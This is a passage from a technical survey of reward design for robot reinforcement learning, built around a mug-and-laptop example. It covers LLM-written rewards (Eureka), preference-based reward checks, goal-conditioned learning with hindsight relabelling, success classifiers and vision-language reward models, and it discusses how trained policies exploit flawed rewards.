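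A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". If a sheet of paper surrounds the mark on the desk, the arm has to consider that paper might carry a penalty of 20. In the worst case, every delivery is then worth −14 or less, so the arm leaves the mug where it is.

The method can also recover the true reward only if it is among the robot's candidate rewards, and the experiments used only weighted sums. The model of the designer assumes random errors, but Booth and colleagues found experts making the same mistake in the same direction. A designer who forgets that rewards add up will write rewards to which the model assigns very low probability, and the robot will draw the wrong conclusions from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not use human designers in their experiments and left systematic errors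 for later work.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose environments to the designer rather than only act cautiously. The robot tracks which reward functions could still be the true one and picks the environment where it expects the designer's answer to narrow them down the most. The designer revises the reward for that environment, and the process repeats. In the mug example, the desk with the pile of books is a useful choice because the designer's revision there would distinguish a laptop penalty of 3 from one of 7, which a revision for the clear desk would not do. In a simulated driving task, with both simulated designers and robotics experts, He and Dragan found that this method turned up more difficult cases and made reward design faster. The robot can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so it could not test the laptop penalty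 in a simulator without laptops.

### Language models that write the reward code

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for much of the reward design loop. The best-known example is Ma and colleagues' system Eureka. It gives GPT-4 a one-line description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code shows which quantities are available, such as the position of each fingertip. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, scores the policies with the benchmark's own fitness function, and keeps the reward whose policy scored best.

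Eureka then gives the model the best reward function and a report of its final score and how each term changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection. If one term barely changed, the model can rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. The model then writes 16 new versions. A run has five such rounds, so it trains 80 policies. When Ma and colleagues left the terms out of the report and gave the model only the scores, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average.

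Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat the human-written ones on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent on a scale normalised to human performance. With a curriculum that started from an easier task, a simulated five-fingered hand also learned to spin a pen. The comparison favoured the human designers in some ways, because the learner settings had been tuned by other researchers for the human-written rewards. But Eureka searched with the same fitness function that decided the winner, so its search ignores whatever that function leaves out, just as a count of delivered mugs leaves out the laptop.

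To address this problem, Ma and colleagues tried replacing the score with human feedback. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments on its gait, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of this runner and of one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained using human comments, though it was a little slower.

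Other researchers have also changed the judge. *REvolve* uses people. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as finding a reward that trains a policy to satisfy an instruction, given as text or video. Its system uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to split the instruction into subtasks and score frames of the robot's attempt against each one, and it never uses the benchmark's score.

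### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own tasks, models and training budgets, so their results were hard to compare. The researchers behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 methods in a single framework called BIRD and ran six of them on 21 simulated tasks. These were Eureka, *REvolve*, *RDA* and three others:

- RF-Agent arranges its past reward functions in a search tree and can return to an earlier branch.
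- R\* swaps terms between old reward functions and adjusts their numbers.
- CARD writes one reward per round and refuses to train on it if it gives stored failures higher returns than stored successes.

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search. *REvolve*, which here used the benchmark score instead of human judges, did best overall. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

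The researchers also took 30 design choices from these methods and from their own ideas, and switched each one on separately in up to three methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its return under its own reward was highest, instead of the final policy;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking reward functions by whether the policy succeeded at the task;
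- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation.

The other 26 showed no clear benefit, including some that earlier work had proposed as improvements. Later rounds matter less than Eureka's results suggest. With a total of 16 reward functions to try, writing them all at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds on seven of ten tabletop tasks. Revising did help on three of the harder tasks. In most cases, later rounds only changed the weights of existing terms. The rewards also didn't get closer to the ones the benchmarks' designers had written, and closeness to those didn't predict how well the policies scored.

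The researchers then started from *RDA* and combined a few simple choices, changing one thing at a time. After 24 attempts, they had a method that beat five of the six published methods without using the benchmark score. A second version, which ranks rewards using the reward supplied with each benchmark, beat all six.

### High scores and strange behaviour

A better score is an improvement only if it measures the right thing, so two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies for how completely the robot had done the task. For most clips they also rated how natural it looked, meaning whether the robot did the task as they expected. They didn't know which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

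| Group of tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (an arm at a table) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies that hop, swim or balance) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (an arm that helps a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid that walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

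On the tabletop tasks, people and benchmarks mostly agree. The low correlations in the last two rows have different causes. In the Assistax clips, the arm reaches the patient and seems to be doing its job, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool is touching the right spot. The benchmark has access to the contact forces, which viewers can't see in a video, so people were often wrong about these clips. One example is the policy that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons while scoring well on the hand-designed reward. It did badly on a separate Assistax reward for patients' preferences.

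In HumanoidBench, the problem is the reward function, which gives points for staying upright and moving at the right speed, and a robot can do that without walking. Nine of the 67 policies in the clips got more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies.

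Both raters were among the paper's authors, and they agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). The figure for Assistax is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.76. Still, the humanoids clearly don't walk like people. The vision-language model that judged the policies was about as accurate as the human raters on bad and middling policies, but on good ones its average distance from the benchmark score was nearly twice theirs. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less guidance as its policies improve.

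### Checking a reward against people's preferences

Eureka needs a full training run to find out whether a reward is any good. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that works before any training. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of attempts and says which is better. The engineer then calculates the return of each attempt under the proposed reward and counts how often the two agree. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

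σ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. The full formula, a version of Kendall's correlation, adjusts for ties. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

The mug's owner ranks the attempts B, C, A. On the clear desk, the engineer's successive rewards compare with this as follows:

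| Laptop penalty | Returns | Pairs in the owner's order | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 6, B 4, C 0 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |
| 3 | B 4, A 3, C 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 7 | B 4, C 0, A −1 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The coefficient differs between penalties of 3 and 7 even without the books, because it also depends on the order of the two attempts that the arm doesn't choose. With a penalty of 3, going over the laptop still ranks above leaving the mug alone, which is the fault that the pile of books revealed.

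People can also rank gambles. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving reward worth 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the gamble) form six pairs, and the reward gets one of them wrong, so the coefficient is 0.67. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if all the attempts start from the same situation.

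Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. Some choices were made with the help of a coefficient that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches an expert's. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient, up from 65 per cent without it, and found the work easier. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it was more consistent than a real person's would be.

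Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners chose the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a pad. All of them saw which clip an expert preferred in each of 15 pairs, and the return their own weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Spacecraft trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, against 20 per cent for the other five. The difference is statistically significant, but with groups this small the true effect could be quite different.

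Choosing the weights was slow even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 changes per person compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer fit the weights to the expert's 148 comparisons, using a smoothed version of the coefficient. The fitted reward led to successful landings 70 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the reward that comes with Lunar Lander, so the comparisons or the fitting still missed some of what a good reward needs.

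A high coefficient is evidence only about the attempts that someone ranked. If the mug's owner ranks only attempts on an empty desk, a reward without a laptop penalty can get a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied attempts, for example from agents trained on different rewards.

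## Defined goals: telling a robot what to reach and not how

A written reward function needs a weight for everything that matters in a task, and experts and language models both get weights wrong. A defined goal has no weights and specifies only the result, such as "the mug is on the mark". The robot has to learn how to get it there during training.

Formally, a goal *g* is a yes-or-no test on states, where f_g(s) is 1 if state *s* passes and 0 if it doesn't. The states that pass make up the goal set, and the robot succeeds by reaching any of them. The mug's test checks only its position, so the goal set includes states with the handle pointing left or right, and even states where the mug is on the mark but coffee has spilled into the keyboard.

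People state goals in several forms:

- **Coordinates.** The mug must stand within 2 cm of a given point. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used goals of this kind, a target position for an object plus a tolerance.
- **An image.** The owner photographs the desk with the mug on the mark. This is easy to do, but the picture also fixes things the owner doesn't care about, such as where a pen lies.
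- **An instruction.** The owner tells the robot to put the mug on the mark. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, defines a task as an instruction, a scene and a test of whether a state satisfies the instruction. A policy's score is its probability of passing that test within a time limit.

A policy that takes the goal as an input is called goal-conditioned and written π(a | s, g). One trained policy can then make the arm put the mug on any mark, because the mark is part of its input.

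### Why a goal favours the fastest route

With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the discount factor makes the robot prefer faster paths, as it did when delivery was the mug task's only reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, path A is worth 0.656 and path B 0.531, so the arm takes path A, over the laptop.

*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for goals in general, the value of an action is proportional to the discounted probability of reaching the goal if the robot stays there once it arrives. For an attempt that arrives after *T* seconds with probability *p*, the discounted probability is p × γᵀ.

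A faster path can therefore score higher even if it is less reliable. Path A is two seconds shorter than path B, so it scores higher as long as its chance of success is more than 0.9² = 81 per cent of path B's. Suppose the arm always delivers the mug along path B, but on path A the mug slips and lands on the laptop in 15 attempts out of 100. Path A then scores 0.85 × 0.656 = 0.558, compared with 0.531 for path B.

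A discount factor closer to 1 weakens this preference. At 0.99 per second, path A scores higher only if it is at least 98 per cent as reliable as path B. Engineers usually set γ per step, however, so a value that looks mild can discount later rewards heavily. For an arm that acts ten times a second, 0.99 per step is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90 per second.

Some engineers instead give a reward of −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal. With γ at 0.9 per second, path A scores −3.44, path B scores −4.69, and an arm that never arrives scores −10. Each score is the earlier one multiplied by 10, minus 10, so the arm makes the same choices.

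Discounting can also discourage damage, but only when the damage delays the robot. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained one network to steer up to eight arms through 40 reaching tasks in a shared workspace. Their simulator holds an arm still for a step if its next movement would cause a collision. In theory, the lost time and the discount should be enough to teach the arms to avoid each other, but Lai and colleagues found that an explicit collision penalty led to fewer collisions and faster solutions. In the mug example, discounting works against the owner even in theory, because the risky path is quicker.

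### Learning from attempts that missed

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a row of *n* switches to show how hard it is to learn from a sparse reward. The learner flips one switch per step to match a target pattern, and gets −1 for every step until it does. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so the learner will practically never see any reward except −1. A standard learning algorithm solved this puzzle only up to 13 switches, but the same algorithm solved it with 50 when combined with their method, hindsight experience replay.

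Their method uses the fact that an attempt that misses its goal still ends somewhere:

1. The training program picks a goal and a starting state, and the robot makes an attempt with its current policy.
2. The program stores every step of the attempt in memory: the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
3. It picks one or more outcomes that the attempt did reach, stores each step again with such an outcome in place of the original goal, and recalculates the reward.
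4. It draws steps at random from memory, originals and copies alike, and trains the policy on them.

Suppose the arm should carry the mug 120 cm to the mark, at 30 cm per second, but puts it down after 90 cm. The program stores these steps:

| Movement of the mug | Reward if the goal is 120 cm | Reward if the goal is 90 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 30 to 60 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 60 to 90 cm | −1 | 0 |

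The middle column records only a failure. The algorithm can learn from the right-hand column that moving 30 cm forward is the right action when the mug is 30 cm short of its goal. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, it may also apply this when the mug is at 90 cm, 30 cm short of the real mark. Neither column records what the mug passed over.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best results came from relabelling each step with four or eight states reached later in the same attempt. The arm also learned faster when it practised many goals, even if the engineers cared about only one.

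Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, but these failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest that such a reward penalizes clumsy early attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

They then moved the lifting policy to a real arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and failed when the camera introduced small errors. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all 5.

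In the lifting task, half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers couldn't otherwise get the arm to learn. They later found that the arm could learn without this if some of the targets were on the table. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the three tasks without the head start, relabelling alone failed every time on one of them. Relabelling teaches a robot to reach places near those it already reaches, so an arm that never grasps anything by chance gets no examples of lifting.

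The method also requires that the engineer can say which goal any given state satisfies and can recalculate the reward for any goal. Both are easy when the goal is a position, since the goal a state satisfies is wherever the object is. And the goal must not affect the physics. A mug slides the same way whichever mark the arm was aiming for, so a record made for one goal is valid for another.

Where these conditions hold, relabelling can replace much of the reward design. Lai and colleagues rewarded their arms only for completing tasks. For each failed attempt, they stored an imaginary version in which some of the tasks were at points the arms had passed through. This worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, so they used no shaping.

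Hindsight experience replay keeps the original record of each attempt, so the robot can still learn that the attempt failed. Some later methods drop the reward altogether and train the robot to imitate its own relabelled attempts. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that such a robot never learns from its mistakes. In their example, a rover sets off for point B, ends up at point C, and stores the trip as a perfect example of how to reach C. Training on such examples reinforces the robot's early wandering habits.

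Zhang and colleagues train a second network to estimate how close two states are, based on how near each other they occur in the robot's own attempts. If the rover ended far from B by this measure, training lowers the rover's estimate of how likely those actions are to lead to B. Their method matched or beat leading relabelling methods on the tasks they tried.

### Relabelling with instructions

A program can read a mug's position directly from the state, but not which instruction the robot has just carried out. If an arm fails to put the green container in the bowl, someone or something has to describe what it did instead.

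Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, leave this to a vision-language model. They train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The robot tries the same instruction several times, eight in most of the simulations, and the training algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average. When every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

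Their system picks a failed attempt from such a group and gives the vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, for example "put the tape in the bowl", or answers that nothing worth naming happened. It then grades every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases. The method worked less well without the list of objects, or when the model had to give a definite answer every time.

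The robot chose its actions while following the old instruction, so learning the new instruction from them calls for a correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over every step so far. Over a long attempt this product usually shrinks to almost nothing, with a median of about two in a trillion. Xu and colleagues instead correct for one step at a time, which is slightly biased but much more stable.

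On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the method reached the ordinary algorithm's final level after 6 rounds of training instead of about 30. On a real arm with the green container, success rose from 0 to 56 per cent in 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent without relabelling. Before this training, the arm often grasped the tape whatever the instruction, so accurate descriptions probably helped it connect words with objects. In a simulated microwave-closing task, Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups and left everything else unchanged. Success fell from 94 per cent to 0, so the match between words and behaviour matters.

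The method helps little when a robot keeps making the same mistake, and a wrong description teaches the robot the wrong lesson. The new instruction also describes only the outcome, so an attempt could still get full credit if the arm knocked over a glass on its way to putting the tape in the bowl.

### Arriving and then falling over

Some policies reach a goal in a way that makes them fail afterwards. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show simulated robots that rush to the goal and then fall over or overshoot into a wall. They trace this to contrastive reinforcement learning, a form of relabelling that trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states that didn't. If a fall ends the attempt, the method can only draw examples from the states before the fall, and it gives them full weight.

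Li and colleagues calculate how much weight each attempt should get. If an attempt lasts *L* more steps before the robot fails, its "survival mass" is 1 − γᴸ. With γ at 0.99, an attempt that fails after 10 more steps has a survival mass of 0.096, and one that fails after 500 more has 0.993. The older method treats both as 1, which overrates the short attempt about tenfold. Early in training, when most attempts end in a fall, this can trap the robot in bad habits.

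The correction weights each example by its survival mass. It also trains a small network to predict the survival mass of any action, and adds the logarithm of that prediction to the action's score. The only extra information it needs is whether the attempt ended in failure. In tests on 12 simulated tasks, the robots spent more time at the goal on all of them. In one task, a humanoid's average time at the goal rose from 22 steps out of 1,000 to 266. But on five tasks, the robots reached the goal in a smaller share of attempts than without the correction.

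The one-bit signal would protect the laptop less. If the engineer ends the attempt whenever the mug spills, the arm loses only that delivery, so path A scores 0.656 times its chance of arriving without a spill. The arm chooses path A over path B as long as fewer than 19 per cent of its trips end in a spill, although a ruined laptop is far worse for the owner than a missing mug. Li and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't deal with harm that doesn't end the attempt, such as a scratch on the desk.

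### What a goal leaves out

The main objection to goals is that they cover little of what people want. The goal leaves out other things the mug's owner cares about, such as how hard the arm presses, what it bumps into, whether it startles anyone, and whether everything else on the desk stays where it was.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures some of what a success test misses. It takes existing simulated benchmarks for instruction-following robots, which record only success, and adds checks for too much contact force, disturbed objects, an unstable grip and contact between parts of the robot. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90 per cent of tabletop tasks on average, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their attempts were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. These figures describe finished policies and not how each one learned,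 so they don't show that training on goals caused the violations.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain why people leave such things out. The world already satisfies most of our wishes, so we don't think of them. Someone who sends a robot through a room full of intact vases is unlikely to mention the vases. Researchers have long called a version of this the frame problem. A full description of a task must also list everything that should stay the same, and that list is much longer than the description of the task itself.

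### Adding rules to the goal

Engineers can add reward terms to a defined goal. For their demonstration on real arms, Lai and colleagues added a small penalty for acceleration, to discourage needless movements, and a reward for returning to the starting position after the last task. This is easy for a few known concerns, but someone has to choose a weight for each added term, which brings back the difficulties of a written reward.

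Designers can avoid choosing weights by setting a hard limit on what the robot may do. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter between the robot's controller and its motors. The system maps the objects around the robot, and a language model infers which situations would be unsafe, such as moving a cup of water above a laptop. The filter then adjusts any command that would lead to one of these situations or to an ordinary collision.

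This would solve the mug problem, since the filter blocks path A however fast it is. It would also work when the pile of books makes the detour longer, where a penalty of 3 failed. But the system has to recognise the laptop, and the language model has to identify the danger. A fixed rule also can't weigh the risk of a spill against the length of the detour. It would keep an empty mug away from the laptop just as strictly as a full one, unless the model also accounts for what is in the mug.

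### Reading wishes from the state of a room

Shah and colleagues propose that a robot can learn what people want from the state of a place when it arrives, without any extra effort from the user. People have usually been living or working there already, so its state reflects their preferences. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is intact, the people there have probably been careful with it.

Their method assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Call the weights of the person's unknown reward function θ and the state the robot finds s₀. The probability of finding that state is

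P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every past trajectory τ that could have ended in s₀. The robot looks for the θ that makes this probability highest, adds the resulting reward to the one it was given, and plans with the total.

Suppose the owner has carried 20 mugs across the desk, and the robot finds a dry laptop. An owner who didn't care about the laptop would have carried half of the mugs over it and spilled one in ten of those. The laptop would then have had a 0.95 probability of staying dry on each trip, and a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of staying dry on all 20. An owner who cared would have gone around it every time, so it would certainly be dry. If the robot starts with even odds that the owner cares, the dry laptop raises that probability to 1 / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. After a single trip, it would be only 0.51.

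Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three alternatives. One robot followed the stated reward literally, one also received a penalty for any change to the features of the world, and one received a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Wishes inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
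| Vase on the robot's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Toy train moving on a track | Breaks it | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Apples in a basket, no stated task | Has nothing to aim for | Does nothing | Picks none | Picks apples |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the reward | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Brings a battery |
| Vase far from the person's usual route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

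The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. Both penalties also stopped robots from making changes that people would welcome, such as using up a battery. Inferring people's wishes handled these cases because it distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

The method fails in the last row because the person never had a reason to walk near the vase, so the intact vase wasn't evidence of what the person wanted. Similarly, if the mug's owner always carries mugs along the other side of the desk, the laptop stays dry whether or not the owner cares about it. The robot did avoid the distant vase when it didn't know where the person had started, because the vase would have been in the way from some of the possible starting points.

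The robot also needs a rough idea of how long the person has been acting. The robot learned little when Shah and colleagues set this time too short, but when they set it too long, the robot still learned what to avoid and only misjudged what to do. For example, if the robot wrongly assumes that the person took a hundred steps to pick two apples, the person would seem to hardly want apples.

Inferred wishes can also conflict with the goal, because they mostly favour leaving things as they are. The mug is where the owner put it, so the arm has some reason to leave it there. Shah and colleagues balance the two rewards with a weight they tuned, so their method still requires choosing weights. They also doubt that a robot should act on inferred tasks, since it might pick apples when the person has asked for something else.

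These grid worlds are tiny, and the robot was given their physics and a hand-written list of features that might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed the list and moved to simulated robot bodies, where a program can't go through every possible past. They trained networks to predict the previous action and the previous state, then used them to simulate backwards from the state the robot found. They also simulated forwards under the current estimate of the person's reward. If that estimate wrongly favors breaking the vase, the forward run breaks it and the backward run doesn't, so the algorithm corrects the estimate.

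The method learned to make a simulated cheetah balance on its front leg from a single snapshot of it doing so. This is easier than it sounds because the snapshot included the speed of each joint, and the method still needs a simulator. Recovering a skill is also a different problem from not breaking a vase while pursuing another goal.

Lindner and colleagues don't expect the state of the world to replace other kinds of supervision. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to tidy it, a robot can't tell from the mess how clean he wants it. An old coffee stain on a laptop would be just as misleading about what its owner wants.

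## How a robot finds out whether it reached the goal

Training a robot to reach a goal requires a way to check whether it has succeeded. In a simulator, this takes a line of code because the program stores the exact position of every object. A real robot has only camera images, joint angles and force readings, so engineers have to build a success detector that uses these to determine whether the robot reached the goal.

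A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still mislead the robot. Suppose an untrained arm delivers the mug once in 100 attempts, and its detector accepts every delivery but also accepts 1 in 100 failures. In 10,000 attempts, the arm receives 100 rewards for deliveries and 99 for failures. About half of the rewards are for failures, and training makes those failures more common along with the deliveries. Missed successes usually do less harm, because they waste good examples without rewarding bad ones.

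### Rules based on sensor readings

A robot can use its gripper to check whether it has grasped an object. In *DISF* (2025), a paper on planning grasps, the robot lifts the object, is told to close its gripper again, and waits one second. If the fingers are still more than 3 mm apart, the grasp counts as a success, since an empty gripper would have closed almost completely. This rule doesn't require estimating the object's exact position, and it avoids the drift and noise of force sensors. But it would count a firm grip on anything thinner than 3 mm, such as a sheet of paper, as a failure.

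An earlier grasping system, described in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), had the same problem with small and thin objects, so it added a second test that compares two photographs of the bin. The robot takes one after the grasp attempt, with its arm out of view, and another after trying to drop whatever it holds back into the bin. If the photographs match, the gripper was empty. *QT-Opt* (2018) used this comparison as the whole reward, 1 if enough had changed between the images and 0 otherwise. The trained policy grasped successfully in 96 per cent of attempts. The researchers checked 28 attempts that the test had marked as failures and found that 3 had succeeded, possibly because small objects change too little of the image.

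These rules depend on the hardware. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020), a report from a robot competition, describes a different check for each of three tools. For the suction tool, the team measured air pressure in the tube, which drops when an object seals the cup. For the general gripper, they measured how far it closed. The precision gripper was too flexible for that, so the robot held its tip in front of a red surface and a camera checked the colour.

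None of these rules could tell whether a mug is standing on a mark. The owner could put a scale under the mark, but a book of the same weight would also pass. For other tasks, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for doors. Someone has to install the equipment for each new task, so a robot can't learn this way in an ordinary room.

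### Classifiers trained on pictures of success

Engineers can train a classifier to recognise success instead of writing a rule. They collect photographs of finished and unfinished tasks and use them to train a network that estimates the probability that a new image shows success. The robot's reward is usually the natural logarithm of that probability, so an image rated 1 per cent likely to show success earns −4.6, one rated 50 per cent earns −0.7, and one rated 99 per cent earns about −0.01. The probability often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so the reward can also guide the robot towards it.

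However, the policy learns to produce whatever images the classifier rates highly, including kinds that were not in the classifier's training set. Suppose the owner takes all the success photographs just after the arm has put the mug down, with the gripper still above the mark, and all the failure photographs with the arm elsewhere. The classifier may learn to detect the gripper above the mark instead of the mug on it. The arm would then get a high reward for hovering over the mark without the mug. The classifier would still do well on a test set of similar photographs, because none of them would show the gripper over an empty mark.

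Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, known as VICE, keep training the classifier while the robot learns:

1. A person supplies examples of success.
2. The robot makes attempts with its current policy.
3. The classifier trains to separate the examples from the states the robot has just visited.
4. The policy trains on the updated classifier's reward, and the process repeats from step 2.

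If the arm starts hovering over the empty mark, images of hovering enter the training set as failures and stop earning reward.

This seems to have an obvious flaw, since the robot's successes also enter the training set as failures. Stanford CS 224R explains why the method can still work. Suppose that half of each training batch consists of the person's examples and half of the robot's own states, and that a share *f* of the robot's states are successes that look just like the examples. An ideal classifier then rates a successful state at

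1 / (1 + f)

When training uses equal numbers of success examples and the robot's own states, a successful state is rated 1 if the robot never succeeds and 0.5 if it always does. A state that never appears among the examples is rated 0, so success stays more rewarding than failure. With nine of the robot's states for every example, the rating of a successful state becomes 1 / (1 + 9f), where f is the fraction of the time the robot succeeds. That rating falls to 0.1 for a robot that always succeeds. In practice, this kind of training can also be unstable.

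Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on success states and states that a random policy had visited. A simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. On average, it ended 3.93 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier, farther than it had started, and 0.62 metres away with VICE. A simulated arm pushing an object also failed with the fixed classifier and did much better with VICE. Both robots came closer to their goals with VICE than with a true yes-or-no signal of success, probably because the classifier's reward gives more guidance before the first success. However, the arm needed 10,000 examples of success, which would be a lot for a person to photograph.

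Singh and colleagues reduced this burden by having the robot occasionally ask a person whether an image shows success. Each time, it asks about the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success among those collected since the last question. This worked better than the usual approach of asking about the images the classifier is least sure of. A policy exploits images that the classifier wrongly rates as successes, and only highly rated images can be such mistakes. With 25 to 75 questions per training run, combined with the negatives from VICE, real arms learned in one to four hours to push mugs onto a coaster, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object.

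### One model for many tasks

A classifier trained on mugs and coasters can't detect whether a drawer is open. Researchers have therefore started to turn vision-language models into reward models that score how well a video matches an instruction, ideally for any task and without new examples.

To judge attempts, such a model has to learn what failure looks like, but most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) reversed hindsight relabelling to turn successes into failures. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to show partly finished tasks. Language models wrote the new instructions and filtered out bad examples. The reward models trained on this data score each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5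 (everything done). Lee and colleagues chose five levels because, in simulation, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no verdict.

The researchers compared 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots with human-checked scores. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.665 points on average, against 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. The general models in this ranking date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. Errors also varied widely between robots, and on videos of one two-armed robot the best model's error was 1.394. Without the made-up failures, the average error of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

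Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm on two tasks it had not seen before, with a person, their own model or Google's model providing the reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
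| Person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, policies tended to perform better when the reward model used to train them was more accurate on recorded attempts (a correlation of 0.83). This suggests that accuracy on recorded videos is a useful guide to how well training will go.

In *Large Reward Models* (March 2026), Wu, Yuan and colleagues label progress using time alone. They take 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and treat the first as 0 per cent done, the middle one as 50 per cent and the last as finished. This needs no human labels, but time doesn't always match progress. If an arm fumbles with a mug for half the video, it would be labelled 50 per cent done before it had lifted anything.

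Three separate models were trained: one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, another estimates progress in steps of 10 per cent, and a third predicts whether the task is finished. The third is the most relevant to success detection, but its accuracy was only 69.38 per cent, compared with 69.23 per cent for the original vision-language model. The progress model improved more, with 51 per cent of its estimates within 0.2 of the label, up from 42 per cent.

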